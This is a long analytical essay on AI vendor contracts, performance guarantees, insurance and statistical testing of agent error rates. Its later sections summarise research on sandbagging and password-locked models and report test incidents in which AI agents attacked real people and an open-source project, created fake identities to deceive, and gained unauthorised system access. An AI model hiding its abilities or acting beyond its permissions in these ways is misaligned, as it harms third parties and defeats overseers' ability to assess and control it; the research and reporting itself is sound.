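OpenAI's liability cap and its exclusion of indirect losses do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the supplier knew of a serious fault and hid it, a buyer in Mortenson's position could argue that this was wilful misconduct. Anthropic's liability clause has no matching exception and applies as far as the law permits, so the buyer would need to find a rule of law that overrides it.

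### What uptime credits pay for

An SLA for an AI service may measure little beyond server errors. Under the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals and calculates the percentage of requests in each that do not fail with a 500 error, which signals a fault on the server. Uptime is the average of these percentages. An interval in which the customer sent no requests counts as 100% available.

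AWS promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach its uptime figures, but customers can claim credits whenever the uptime falls short:

| Uptime in the month | Credit | Retailer's credit on a $40,000 bill | Complete outage that would cause it, in a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | 10% | $4,000 | More than 43 minutes, up to 7.2 hours |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% | $10,000 | More than 7.2 hours, up to 36 hours |
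| Under 95.0% | 100% | $40,000 | More than 36 hours |

The outage times hold if the retailer sends requests in every interval. To receive a credit, the retailer must file a claim within about two months, list the affected intervals and supply its own logs. AWS normally applies the credit to future Bedrock bills.

Suppose the retailer has built its agent on Bedrock and the service runs all month without returning an error. The agent resolves 45,000 messages when the retailer needed 60,000, and gets 500 refund decisions wrong when it could tolerate 200. If each of the 300 extra mistakes costs $50, the retailer loses $15,000 on refunds alone, and its staff must handle 15,000 more messages. The retailer gets no credit, because the wrong answers arrived without error codes. A complete outage of 45 minutes would have interrupted only about 100 messages and earned it a $4,000 credit.

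Slow answers also count as successes if they eventually arrive. Customers who need steady capacity can reserve it, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) gives a target of 99.5% uptime for model responses, which still measures only whether the model responds. The older SLA excludes downtime caused by software that repeatedly crashes the model or makes it inoperable, so AWS might owe nothing for some failures of the model itself.

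The credit is also the customer's only remedy for unavailability, "non-performance" or any other failure to provide Bedrock, unless the main agreement says otherwise. A retailer that wants a remedy for bad answers therefore needs a separate clause. That clause could keep the structure of the SLA but measure the share of messages the agent resolves, with a 10% credit if it resolves 55% to 60% and a 25% credit if it resolves fewer. At 45%, the retailer would get $10,000 for the month, which would cover only part of its losses.

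### How common these terms are

Three suppliers are a small sample, and large companies may not be typical. The broadest figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts, to compare AI suppliers with sellers of software as a service (SaaS), which customers use over the internet.

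| Term in the contract | AI suppliers | SaaS suppliers or wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation warranty | 17% | 42% |
| Cap on the supplier's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Commitment to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Rights to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

The gap in documentation warranties between AI suppliers and SaaS companies is large. If the figures are representative, OpenAI's warranty is better than what most AI suppliers offer, but it would be ordinary for a SaaS company. The caps differ much less, as the history of software contracts suggests.

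The article doesn't give the number of AI contracts, their dates or how TermScout chose them, so the difference could partly reflect which companies are in the sample. Young companies, for example, may offer weaker terms whatever they sell. Mack also reports that only 33% of AI suppliers indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all do, so the sample evidently includes many suppliers with less generous terms than theirs. Unless TermScout's contracts include negotiated ones, the data also don't cover what buyers obtain by negotiating.

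AI suppliers promise less to consumers than to business customers. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined six chatbot services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. They archived 21 documents on 6 November 2025, and two people answered 59 questions about each service. A third person with experience of legal terms helped them settle cases where they disagreed or only one had found something.

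None of the six companies gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. None clearly described the features of its service. All made users responsible for outputs and reserved the right to change the service without notice.

Without a description of the service, a customer who thinks a chatbot has become worse has no promised level to compare it with, even before any disclaimer applies. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, in which case courts could refuse to enforce some of them. Their argument is of little use to the retailer, because it relies on consumer rules that protect individuals, and the study leaves out business contracts.

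For agents, the closest evidence concerns programming tools. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 documents for nine tools, using versions last accessed in February. The suppliers generally gave users the rights to generated code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Treude mainly criticises the terms for treating whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however many steps the agent took alone. That made sense for a tool that suggested a line of code for a programmer to accept, but it makes less sense for one that changes a whole program with little supervision.

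Treude calls the findings preliminary. Most of the documents are terms for individual users, and for one of the nine tools, the only document is an SLA, so the study provides little evidence about what large companies negotiate.

Disclaimers of this kind are common well beyond AI. ConductAtlas' *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) classifies an OpenAI clause that disclaims any warranty that content will be accurate or that defects will be corrected. ConductAtlas found clauses of the same general type on 292 of 352 platforms (83%), including Netflix. The "as is" clause therefore reveals little about how confident an AI supplier is in its product. The missing documentation warranty is better evidence that AI suppliers are more cautious than other software companies.

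### Charging only for results

A supplier can accept some performance risk without giving a warranty by charging only when the system succeeds. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help.

At that price, the retailer would pay $59,400 in a month when the agent resolved 60,000 messages and $44,550 when it resolved 45,000. The retailer gets the $14,850 reduction automatically, without having to prove a breach, file a claim or worry about a liability cap. The supplier also has a reason to improve the agent after the sale.

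But a lower bill does not compensate the retailer for the work the agent failed to do. If an employee costs $3 per message, the extra 15,000 messages cost $45,000, about three times the saving. The supplier has agreed to earn less if the agent does worse, but it has not promised 60%.

The definition of success creates a second problem. It can count customers who receive a refund that the retailer's policy forbids, since they have good reason to be satisfied, as well as customers who give up. An agent that approved every refund request would probably raise its resolution rate and the supplier's income while breaking the retailer's 2% limit on wrong decisions. The retailer would need to exclude wrong refunds from the resolutions it pays for, or deduct their cost, and would have to check a sample of refunds to find them.

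Intercom has also advertised a guarantee of up to $1 million for its AI agent, Fin. The value of such an offer depends on what triggers it. A refund for customers who are unhappy after a trial limits what they can lose on fees. A payment when the agent misses an agreed resolution rate commits the supplier to a minimum level of performance, and could also cover some of the cost of the unresolved messages.

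### Insured performance

A supplier that wants to promise a resolution rate but could not survive a large claim can buy insurance. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It first assesses the supplier's system, then covers what the supplier owes its customer if performance falls short of the guarantee. The customer then has less reason to worry that a small supplier can't pay.

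Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It gave the example of a chatbot that provides correct information 95% of the time when Armilla assesses it and later falls to 85%. A decline of that size could trigger a payment, but the original 5% error rate could not, because the insurer knew about it when setting the price. Such a policy would cover the retailer against an agent that gets worse, but the retailer or the supplier would still bear any losses from the ordinary error rate.

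The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. It sets requirements for AI agents in areas such as security, safety and reliability. A supplier that passes the audit can show customers its certificate, and an insurer can use the same audit to decide whether to cover the agent. The certificate alone is weaker than a performance guarantee, because the retailer learns that the supplier passed certain checks but gets money for a wrong refund only if a contract or insurance policy provides for it.

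Insurers find a promise easiest to price when it covers a narrow task with a record of past results. Resolution rates fit well. An agent that has handled millions of messages for hundreds of shops has shown how often it falls below 60%, and the contract can fix the payment in advance. Suppose the record suggests that 5% of customers will see the agent miss its target in a year, and each of them will receive $150,000. The expected cost per customer is:

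0.05 × $150,000 = $7,500

The insurer adds a margin to the expected cost of claims for expenses, profit and uncertainty. It doesn't need to understand why the model fails, as long as next year's customers and messages resemble last year's. A promise that the agent will never disclose personal data is much harder to price, because a clean record of a few years is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. An update to the model can also make an old record misleading.

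### When one fault hits every customer

The $7,500 is a good guide only if customers' failures are mostly independent. Some are, such as when one shop's agent does badly because its help pages are out of date. But if a hundred shops use the same model and the developer releases a bad update, all hundred may miss their targets in the same month.

An insurer can estimate how much its yearly payments will vary with a standard formula. Let *n* be the number of customers, *p* the chance that each one claims, *L* the payment per claim and *ρ* the correlation between any two customers' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (they always fail together). Then:

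standard deviation of total payments = *L* × √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

With 100 customers, a 5% chance of a claim and payments of $150,000, the expected total is always $750,000. The spread around it changes a great deal:

| Correlation between failures | Standard deviation of total payments |
|---|---|
| 0 | About $330,000 |
| 0.1 | About $1.1 million |
| 1 | About $3.3 million |

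If failures are independent, the insurer has only about a 3% chance of facing ten or more claims, which would cost at least $1.5 million. If all the agents fail together, it pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $15 million in the other. It must have access to that $15 million at all times, and keeping that much capital available can cost more than the expected claims of $750,000 a year. At 10% a year, it would cost $1.5 million.

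Selling more policies solves the problem only if failures are independent. In that case, going from 100 customers to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation per customer from about $3,300 to about $330. At a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from about $10,800 to $10,300. The insurer also has little data for estimating the correlation, because a fault that affects every user of a widely used model may not have happened yet.

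Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance, effective January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would not normally have paid for the retailer's wrong refunds, but it might have paid a claim over the dangerous mixture of cleaning products the agent recommended. A retailer whose insurer has added the exclusion may have to pay that claim itself, and the supplier's standard terms are unlikely to help.

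Insurers can also keep offering cover but limit their total exposure to any one model. Suppose the insurer in the example will pay at most $5 million for failures that share a cause. If one shop's agent fails because of its own help pages, the shop gets its full $150,000. If a model update causes all hundred agents to fail, each shop gets $50,000. The limit makes the insurance affordable, but shops receive the least when the model itself is at fault. To reduce the risk of many agents failing at once, the insurer could spread its policies across several developers' models, or require suppliers to keep an earlier version ready in case an update goes wrong.

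## Abilities and failures discovered after release

An insurer can price a promise about resolution rates because an agent's record shows how it usually performs. The second premise of the argument against guarantees is that this record is incomplete, so the retailer signs before anyone knows everything the agent can do or all the ways it can fail. This is true of current AI models, but how much it weakens a guarantee depends on the kind of promise the supplier makes.

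### What it means for a model to have an ability

How well a language model does a task depends heavily on the prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes an ability that a model exhibits from one that it possesses. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. An ability is hidden from a tester if the model possesses it but the tester doesn't know which prompt brings it out.

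The elicitation gap is the amount that testers have missed on a particular task:

elicitation gap = best score the model can reach within a stated budget − best score testers have recorded

The budget must specify how many attempts, which tools and how much extra training are allowed, because most models improve with more of them. Suppose the agent resolves 60% of messages in the supplier's tests, and a customer later reaches 70% by telling it to look up the order before it answers. On a budget of prompting alone, the gap between the tested rate and the best achievable rate was at least ten percentage points, and it may have been larger, since someone could still find a better prompt.

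Capability overhang is ability that released systems already have but users have not yet found or used. It depends on use rather than testing. If the supplier's engineers know a better prompt that no customer uses, an overhang exists even though the engineers' tests have missed nothing.

### Finding an ability or creating one

Suppose the supplier promises in January that the agent cannot retrieve other customers' records. After more training in June, the agent turns out to be able to do so. If a clever user could have got the January version to do this, the promise was false from the start. If the June training created the ability, the promise was true when the supplier made it, and the dispute is about whether it covered later versions.

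Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a way to tell whether post-training elicits a capability or creates one. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite limits on sampling, search and training. Post-training is elicitation when it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creation when it enlarges the set. The limits are necessary because a language model gives almost every sequence of words some tiny probability, so in theory it can produce nearly anything.

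One common kind of post-training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Li and Liu give the ideal result as:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent gets a difficult kind of complaint right once in 1,000 attempts, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Training raises the success rate only to about 0.3% with β at 1, but to 13% with β at 0.2 and 96% with β at 0.1. The training only multiplies the odds of something the agent already did occasionally, though a rise from 0.1% to 96% looks like a new ability. If the agent had started at one success in a trillion attempts, the same training with β at 0.1 would have raised its success rate only to about one in 45 million.

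Li and Liu describe four starting points for a behaviour:

| Before post-training | What post-training can do | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The model produces it routinely | Make it more reliable | Elicitation |
| It is rare, but appears if testers draw many answers | Make it common | Elicitation |
| It requires a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Reach it with help from search, tools or feedback on the steps | Creation |
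| The model cannot produce it | Nothing, without new information or a different way of learning | Creation, if it happens at all |

A higher score after training therefore isn't enough to establish whether the ability is new. Giving the old version many more attempts provides better evidence. If the old version succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see a failure, while one who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This check requires the old version, so a retailer that cares whether an ability is new should require the supplier to keep a copy.

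Experts could still disagree about a particular case. Li and Liu present accessible support as an aid to diagnosis, with no single method of measuring it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a different working definition to distinguish teaching from elicitation.

The problem has already come up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic changed without renaming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs simulated computer networks for agents to attack. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that about a month after the model's launch, a newer version completed one of these networks in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before. The result alone doesn't show whether the first version would have succeeded with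 more attempts or better tools.

### How large the gap has been

Early evidence comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They examined fourteen ways of improving a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools, and fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are not comparable, so they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain":

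1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*.
2. Add the improvement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the amount of training computing that would produce the new score without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score as much as training with five times the computing would have. Most improvements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning, where it was needed, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

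| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as much |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A program that lets the model try and compare many actions | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as much |
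| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and one of their extrapolations produced a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, which they considered implausible. The gains also vary by task. Training a model on examples of people following instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. A retailer therefore can't convert a gain of 10 into a number of resolved messages.

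Only some of this ability was already in the model. Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't change it, so the ability must have been there already. A search engine supplies facts the model may never have learned, which is closer to creation in Li and Liu's sense.

Outsiders found some of these uses after OpenAI had released the models. Davidson and colleagues describe several cases:

- AutoGPT is a program that gets GPT-4 to write a list of sub-tasks, put them in order and carry them out, with access to the internet. It was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023.
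- Boiko and colleagues connected several copies of GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. The resulting system planned and ran chemical experiments and synthesised several substances.
- Zhou and colleagues built LATS, the program in the table that tries and compares many actions. With it, the older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test.

OpenAI's staff may have known privately about some of these abilities, but other people built the programs that made them useful. A company that had licensed GPT-4 to draft text also had access to the main component of an autonomous agent, even though the model had not changed.

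### Whether a forecast can limit the surprise

A supplier might reply that it doesn't need to know every future improvement if it can predict the best performance a model is likely to reach. It could then base its promises on that prediction instead of on today's test results.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, provide the best support for this reply. They gathered scores for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others, covering 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark they fitted a curve that relates the computing used in pre-training to the score a model can attain after post-training:

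attainable score = *y*₀ + *L* ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve, *L* is how far the curve can rise, and *a* and *b* determine where and how steeply it rises. Zhang and colleagues wanted 98% of models to score on or below the curve, so they chose a fitting method that penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

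The forecasts were tested by fitting each curve to one period's models and comparing it with the next period's, across four periods, the last ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models on or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curves also performed well on the additional models, which extended the data to March 2026.

The main exception was hard mathematics, where later models kept exceeding the forecast. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Much of that rise may reflect better pre-training of new models, so it doesn't measure how much ability was hidden in the old ones. Even so, the early figure was far too low to serve as a ceiling for models of that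 size.

The curves also indicate where today's elicitation gaps are likely to be large. Just after pre-training, models already score close to the attainable level on knowledge tests, but well below it on hard mathematics and on following instructions. An agent that applies a refund policy depends on following instructions, so its early results may understate what it can do.

For a familiar skill with a stable benchmark, a supplier could use the forecasts to estimate how much further customers might improve an agent's score. The forecasts are less useful for promising that a model cannot do something, because the method deliberately ignores the top 2% of models. One version of a small Llama model scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues note that such outliers can come from overfitting to the test or from leaked questions, which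 is a good reason to ignore them when planning a budget. But a promise that a model lacks an ability fails if even one outlier is genuine. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new training method could raise the whole curve.

The larger problem is that a forecast needs a benchmark, and somebody has to think of a task before writing a benchmark for it. Nobody has one for phrases that get every refund approved. The curves can help predict how well models will do on tasks that people already measure, but they can't identify the tasks that are missing.

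### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

Testers of an ordinary model can't tell how much they have missed, so researchers hide a known ability in a model and check whether a method recovers it.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. The password let them confirm that the ability was still there. They then tried to recover the ability without the password on tasks that included programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code and multiple-choice questions.

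Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when each area had a different password. Poor demonstrations, such as those from a weaker model, were much less effective, and performance often stayed far below the known maximum no matter how many were used.

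They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Abilities that go unnoticed in ordinary models may be harder to recover than those hidden in password-locked models. These models follow a simple rule, and the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into them shortly before hiding it. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

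*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

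The testers spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

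Recovering the ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove concealment, though that matters less to a buyer who only wants to know what a model can do. The demonstration had to come from the task on which the model was underperforming, as training on other tasks did not work. A tester looking for an unknown refund phrase cannot write such a demonstration without already knowing the phrase.

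Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models across two games, and one team of testers, are too few to estimate how often such methods succeed. Their models may also differ from models that learn to sandbag without anyone training them to.

In the newest study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between different parts of a text. They gave four models 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. When the models had the incentive, heads that normally varied together did so less. The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group.

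This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off randomly chosen heads did in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads, though the size of the recovery varied between models. The method lowered accuracy under honest instructions by at most 1.25 percentage points. It requires access to the model's internals and examples of the model both answering honestly and underperforming. A retailer that reaches its agent over the internet normally has neither.

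### Failures that testing missed

In July 2026, AI agents in two AISI cybersecurity challenges attacked people and organisations outside the test. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July and caused no known harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports that agents took 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The agents created fake online identities to deceive people and tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

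Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers deliberately gave the models internet access, turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse, and did not tell the models to stay off the internet. AISI pointed out that Mythos 5's commercial users work under different conditions from those in the test. But customers already had the model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* explains that Anthropic offers it to invited customers for defensive security work, without the safety filters built into its widely available sibling, Fable 5.

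UK AISI could not initially establish when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. This affects what the incident implies for customers, because an agent that thought its targets were fictional might behave differently towards real ones. UK AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the software project.

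AISI was testing the models' hacking skills and expected to find some, but it did not expect the agents to use them where they did. A forecast of benchmark scores would not have prevented this surprise.

A shorter test could easily have missed the problem. If each run had the same 10-in-122 chance of an unsanctioned action, a set of ten runs would have included none about 43% of the time. The real risk varied by model, so a tester using a different model might have needed far more runs.

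Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar failures with a different cause. In three incidents, which the company later revised to four, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and Claude found no other incidents as severe.

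Some failures appear only when people use a system for longer than a test lasts. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before giving its staff wider use of the model as an agent, but long tasks on connected systems are hard to reproduce in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while the company was monitoring internal use.

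Good results in one setting don't show how a model will behave in another. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases. This is useful evidence about those models in that job, but little evidence of how an agent would behave with internet access and a hacking challenge to solve.

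### What a test can support

A successful test is good evidence that a system will meet a guaranteed minimum. If the agent resolves 640 of 1,000 randomly chosen messages in a pilot, the retailer can reasonably expect it to resolve at least 60% of similar messages. Discovering next year that the agent can also write software would not invalidate a 60% guarantee, and discovering a better prompt would make the guarantee easier to meet.

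An undiscovered failure can still break a minimum promise. Once customers start sharing the refund phrase, wrong refunds may exceed the promised 2%. The retailer can prove the breach by counting wrong refunds, without finding the phrase. The sceptic's second premise is therefore true, but it doesn't rule out minimum promises. A supplier that makes one takes on a risk it can't fully describe, and must charge for it.

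The same ignorance is much more damaging when the supplier guarantees an ability limit, because the supplier is promising that no message, tool or sequence of steps will produce the result. One success disproves this, while a failed attempt shows only that one method did not work. In 2023, for example, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agent designs on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. Davidson and colleagues report that none of the four could create a Bitcoin wallet. This showed the limits of those designs, but someone else might have built a better one around the same models.

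Customers also send far more messages than testers do. Suppose one message in a million would make the agent disclose another customer's record. A supplier that tests 10,000 random messages has a 1% chance of finding the fault. The retailer's customers send 1.2 million messages a year, which gives them a 70% chance of triggering it by accident. If a hundred similar shops use the same agent, their customers will almost certainly trigger it in the first month. People deliberately looking for such a fault may find one sooner.

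Conduct limits fall between these cases, because an agent that can disclose records may never do so. Testing can show that disclosure is uncommon in ordinary use, but, as in the AISI incident, a change of setting can matter as much as the number of tests.

A supplier can narrow a promise about a model's abilities by stating how much effort it covers. It might promise that a team with 160 hours, unrestricted prompting and permission to fine-tune the model on sixteen examples could not obtain another customer's record. The retailer could hire a team to test this, and if the team succeeded within these limits, that would prove a breach. The supplier would not be in breach if an attacker succeeded after 500 hours, so the retailer would still need a separate promise to cover the resulting loss.

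## Testing whether a promise was kept

One person can test whether the supplier kept to the retailer's limit of 2% wrong refund decisions by reviewing a large enough sample, which takes little more than a week. The sceptic's third premise, that no practical test shows whether the supplier kept its promise, is therefore false for this limit. It is mostly true for the promise never to disclose another customer's data, because confirming that a failure is very rare takes an enormous number of trials.

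### Checking a 2% error rate

Suppose the retailer picks 500 of the month's refund decisions at random, and its staff find 15 wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate would average 10, so this one seems to have missed its target. But samples vary. The binomial formula gives the chance of finding *k* errors in *n* decisions when the true error rate is *p*:

P(*k* errors) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

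If *n* is 500 and *p* is 2%, the probability of 15 or more errors is about 8%. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out bad luck, so by that convention the retailer hasn't shown a breach. A civil court normally asks only whether a breach is more likely than not. 15 errors might meet that standard, but the supplier would cite the 8% in its defense.

A larger sample settles more cases. Let *p*₀ be the promised rate and *p*₁ the true rate of an agent in breach. The number of decisions to review is roughly:

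*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The value 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accusing a supplier to 5% when its agent's true rate is exactly 2%. The value 0.84 gives the retailer an 80% chance of catching an agent whose true rate is *p*₁.

| True error rate | Decisions to review | Staff time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 200 | 7 hours |
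| 4% | About 400 | 13 hours |
| 3% | About 1,400 | 47 hours |
| 2.5% | About 5,200 | 173 hours |

Proving a small breach takes more reviewed decisions than proving a large one, which is tolerable because small breaches cost the retailer less. The retailer can also add up its monthly samples. Over a year, an agent with a steady 3% error rate would make about 180 errors in 6,000 reviewed decisions, compared with 120 at 2%. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one in a million such yearly checks. Running a separate test at the 5% significance level every month is riskier for the supplier, because an agent with an error rate of exactly 2% would have a 46% chance of failing at least one of the year's twelve tests.

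### Failures too rare to find

If a failure happens with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. The retailer's agent answers 1.2 million messages a year, so it needs two and a half years to answer 3 million. A year without a disclosure supports a rate below one in 400,000, which still allows three disclosures a year.

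Engineers of safety-critical software found decades ago that very high reliability takes too long to confirm by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take, on average, more than a million years to appear with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

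The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the extrapolation implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less strict requirement or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment.

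Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They calculated what a person with no other evidence should believe after a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing:

chance of no failure during a further time *t* = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A year without failures thus gives only even odds of a second. Other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, raises the odds, but they thought it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They preferred to design the surroundings so that nobody depends on the software being nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate protection.

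AI agents are easier to test than flight-control software in one respect, because many copies can run quickly and cheaply. A hundred shops using the same agent together handle 10 million messages a month, so the first 3 million take nine days. A supplier could also simulate the messages. But somebody has to notice every failure, and a simulation provides little evidence about how the agent handles messages that the simulation's designers did not imagine.

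The result on voting matters for suppliers that use a second AI model to check the first. If the agent discloses data in one message in a thousand and the checker misses one disclosure in a thousand, the supplier can't multiply the two rates and promise one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version, so a message that makes the agent fail is more likely than average to make the checker fail too.

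### The grader's mistakes

Companies increasingly use a language model to grade another model's answers, since it can review all 10,000 monthly refund decisions for little money. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. If the agent's error rate is exactly 2%, the most the supplier promised, it makes 200 wrong decisions and 9,800 correct ones. The grader flags 180 of the wrong decisions and 98 of the correct ones. Those 278 flags suggest an error rate of 2.8%, so the supplier appears to have broken its promise even though it met the 2% limit.

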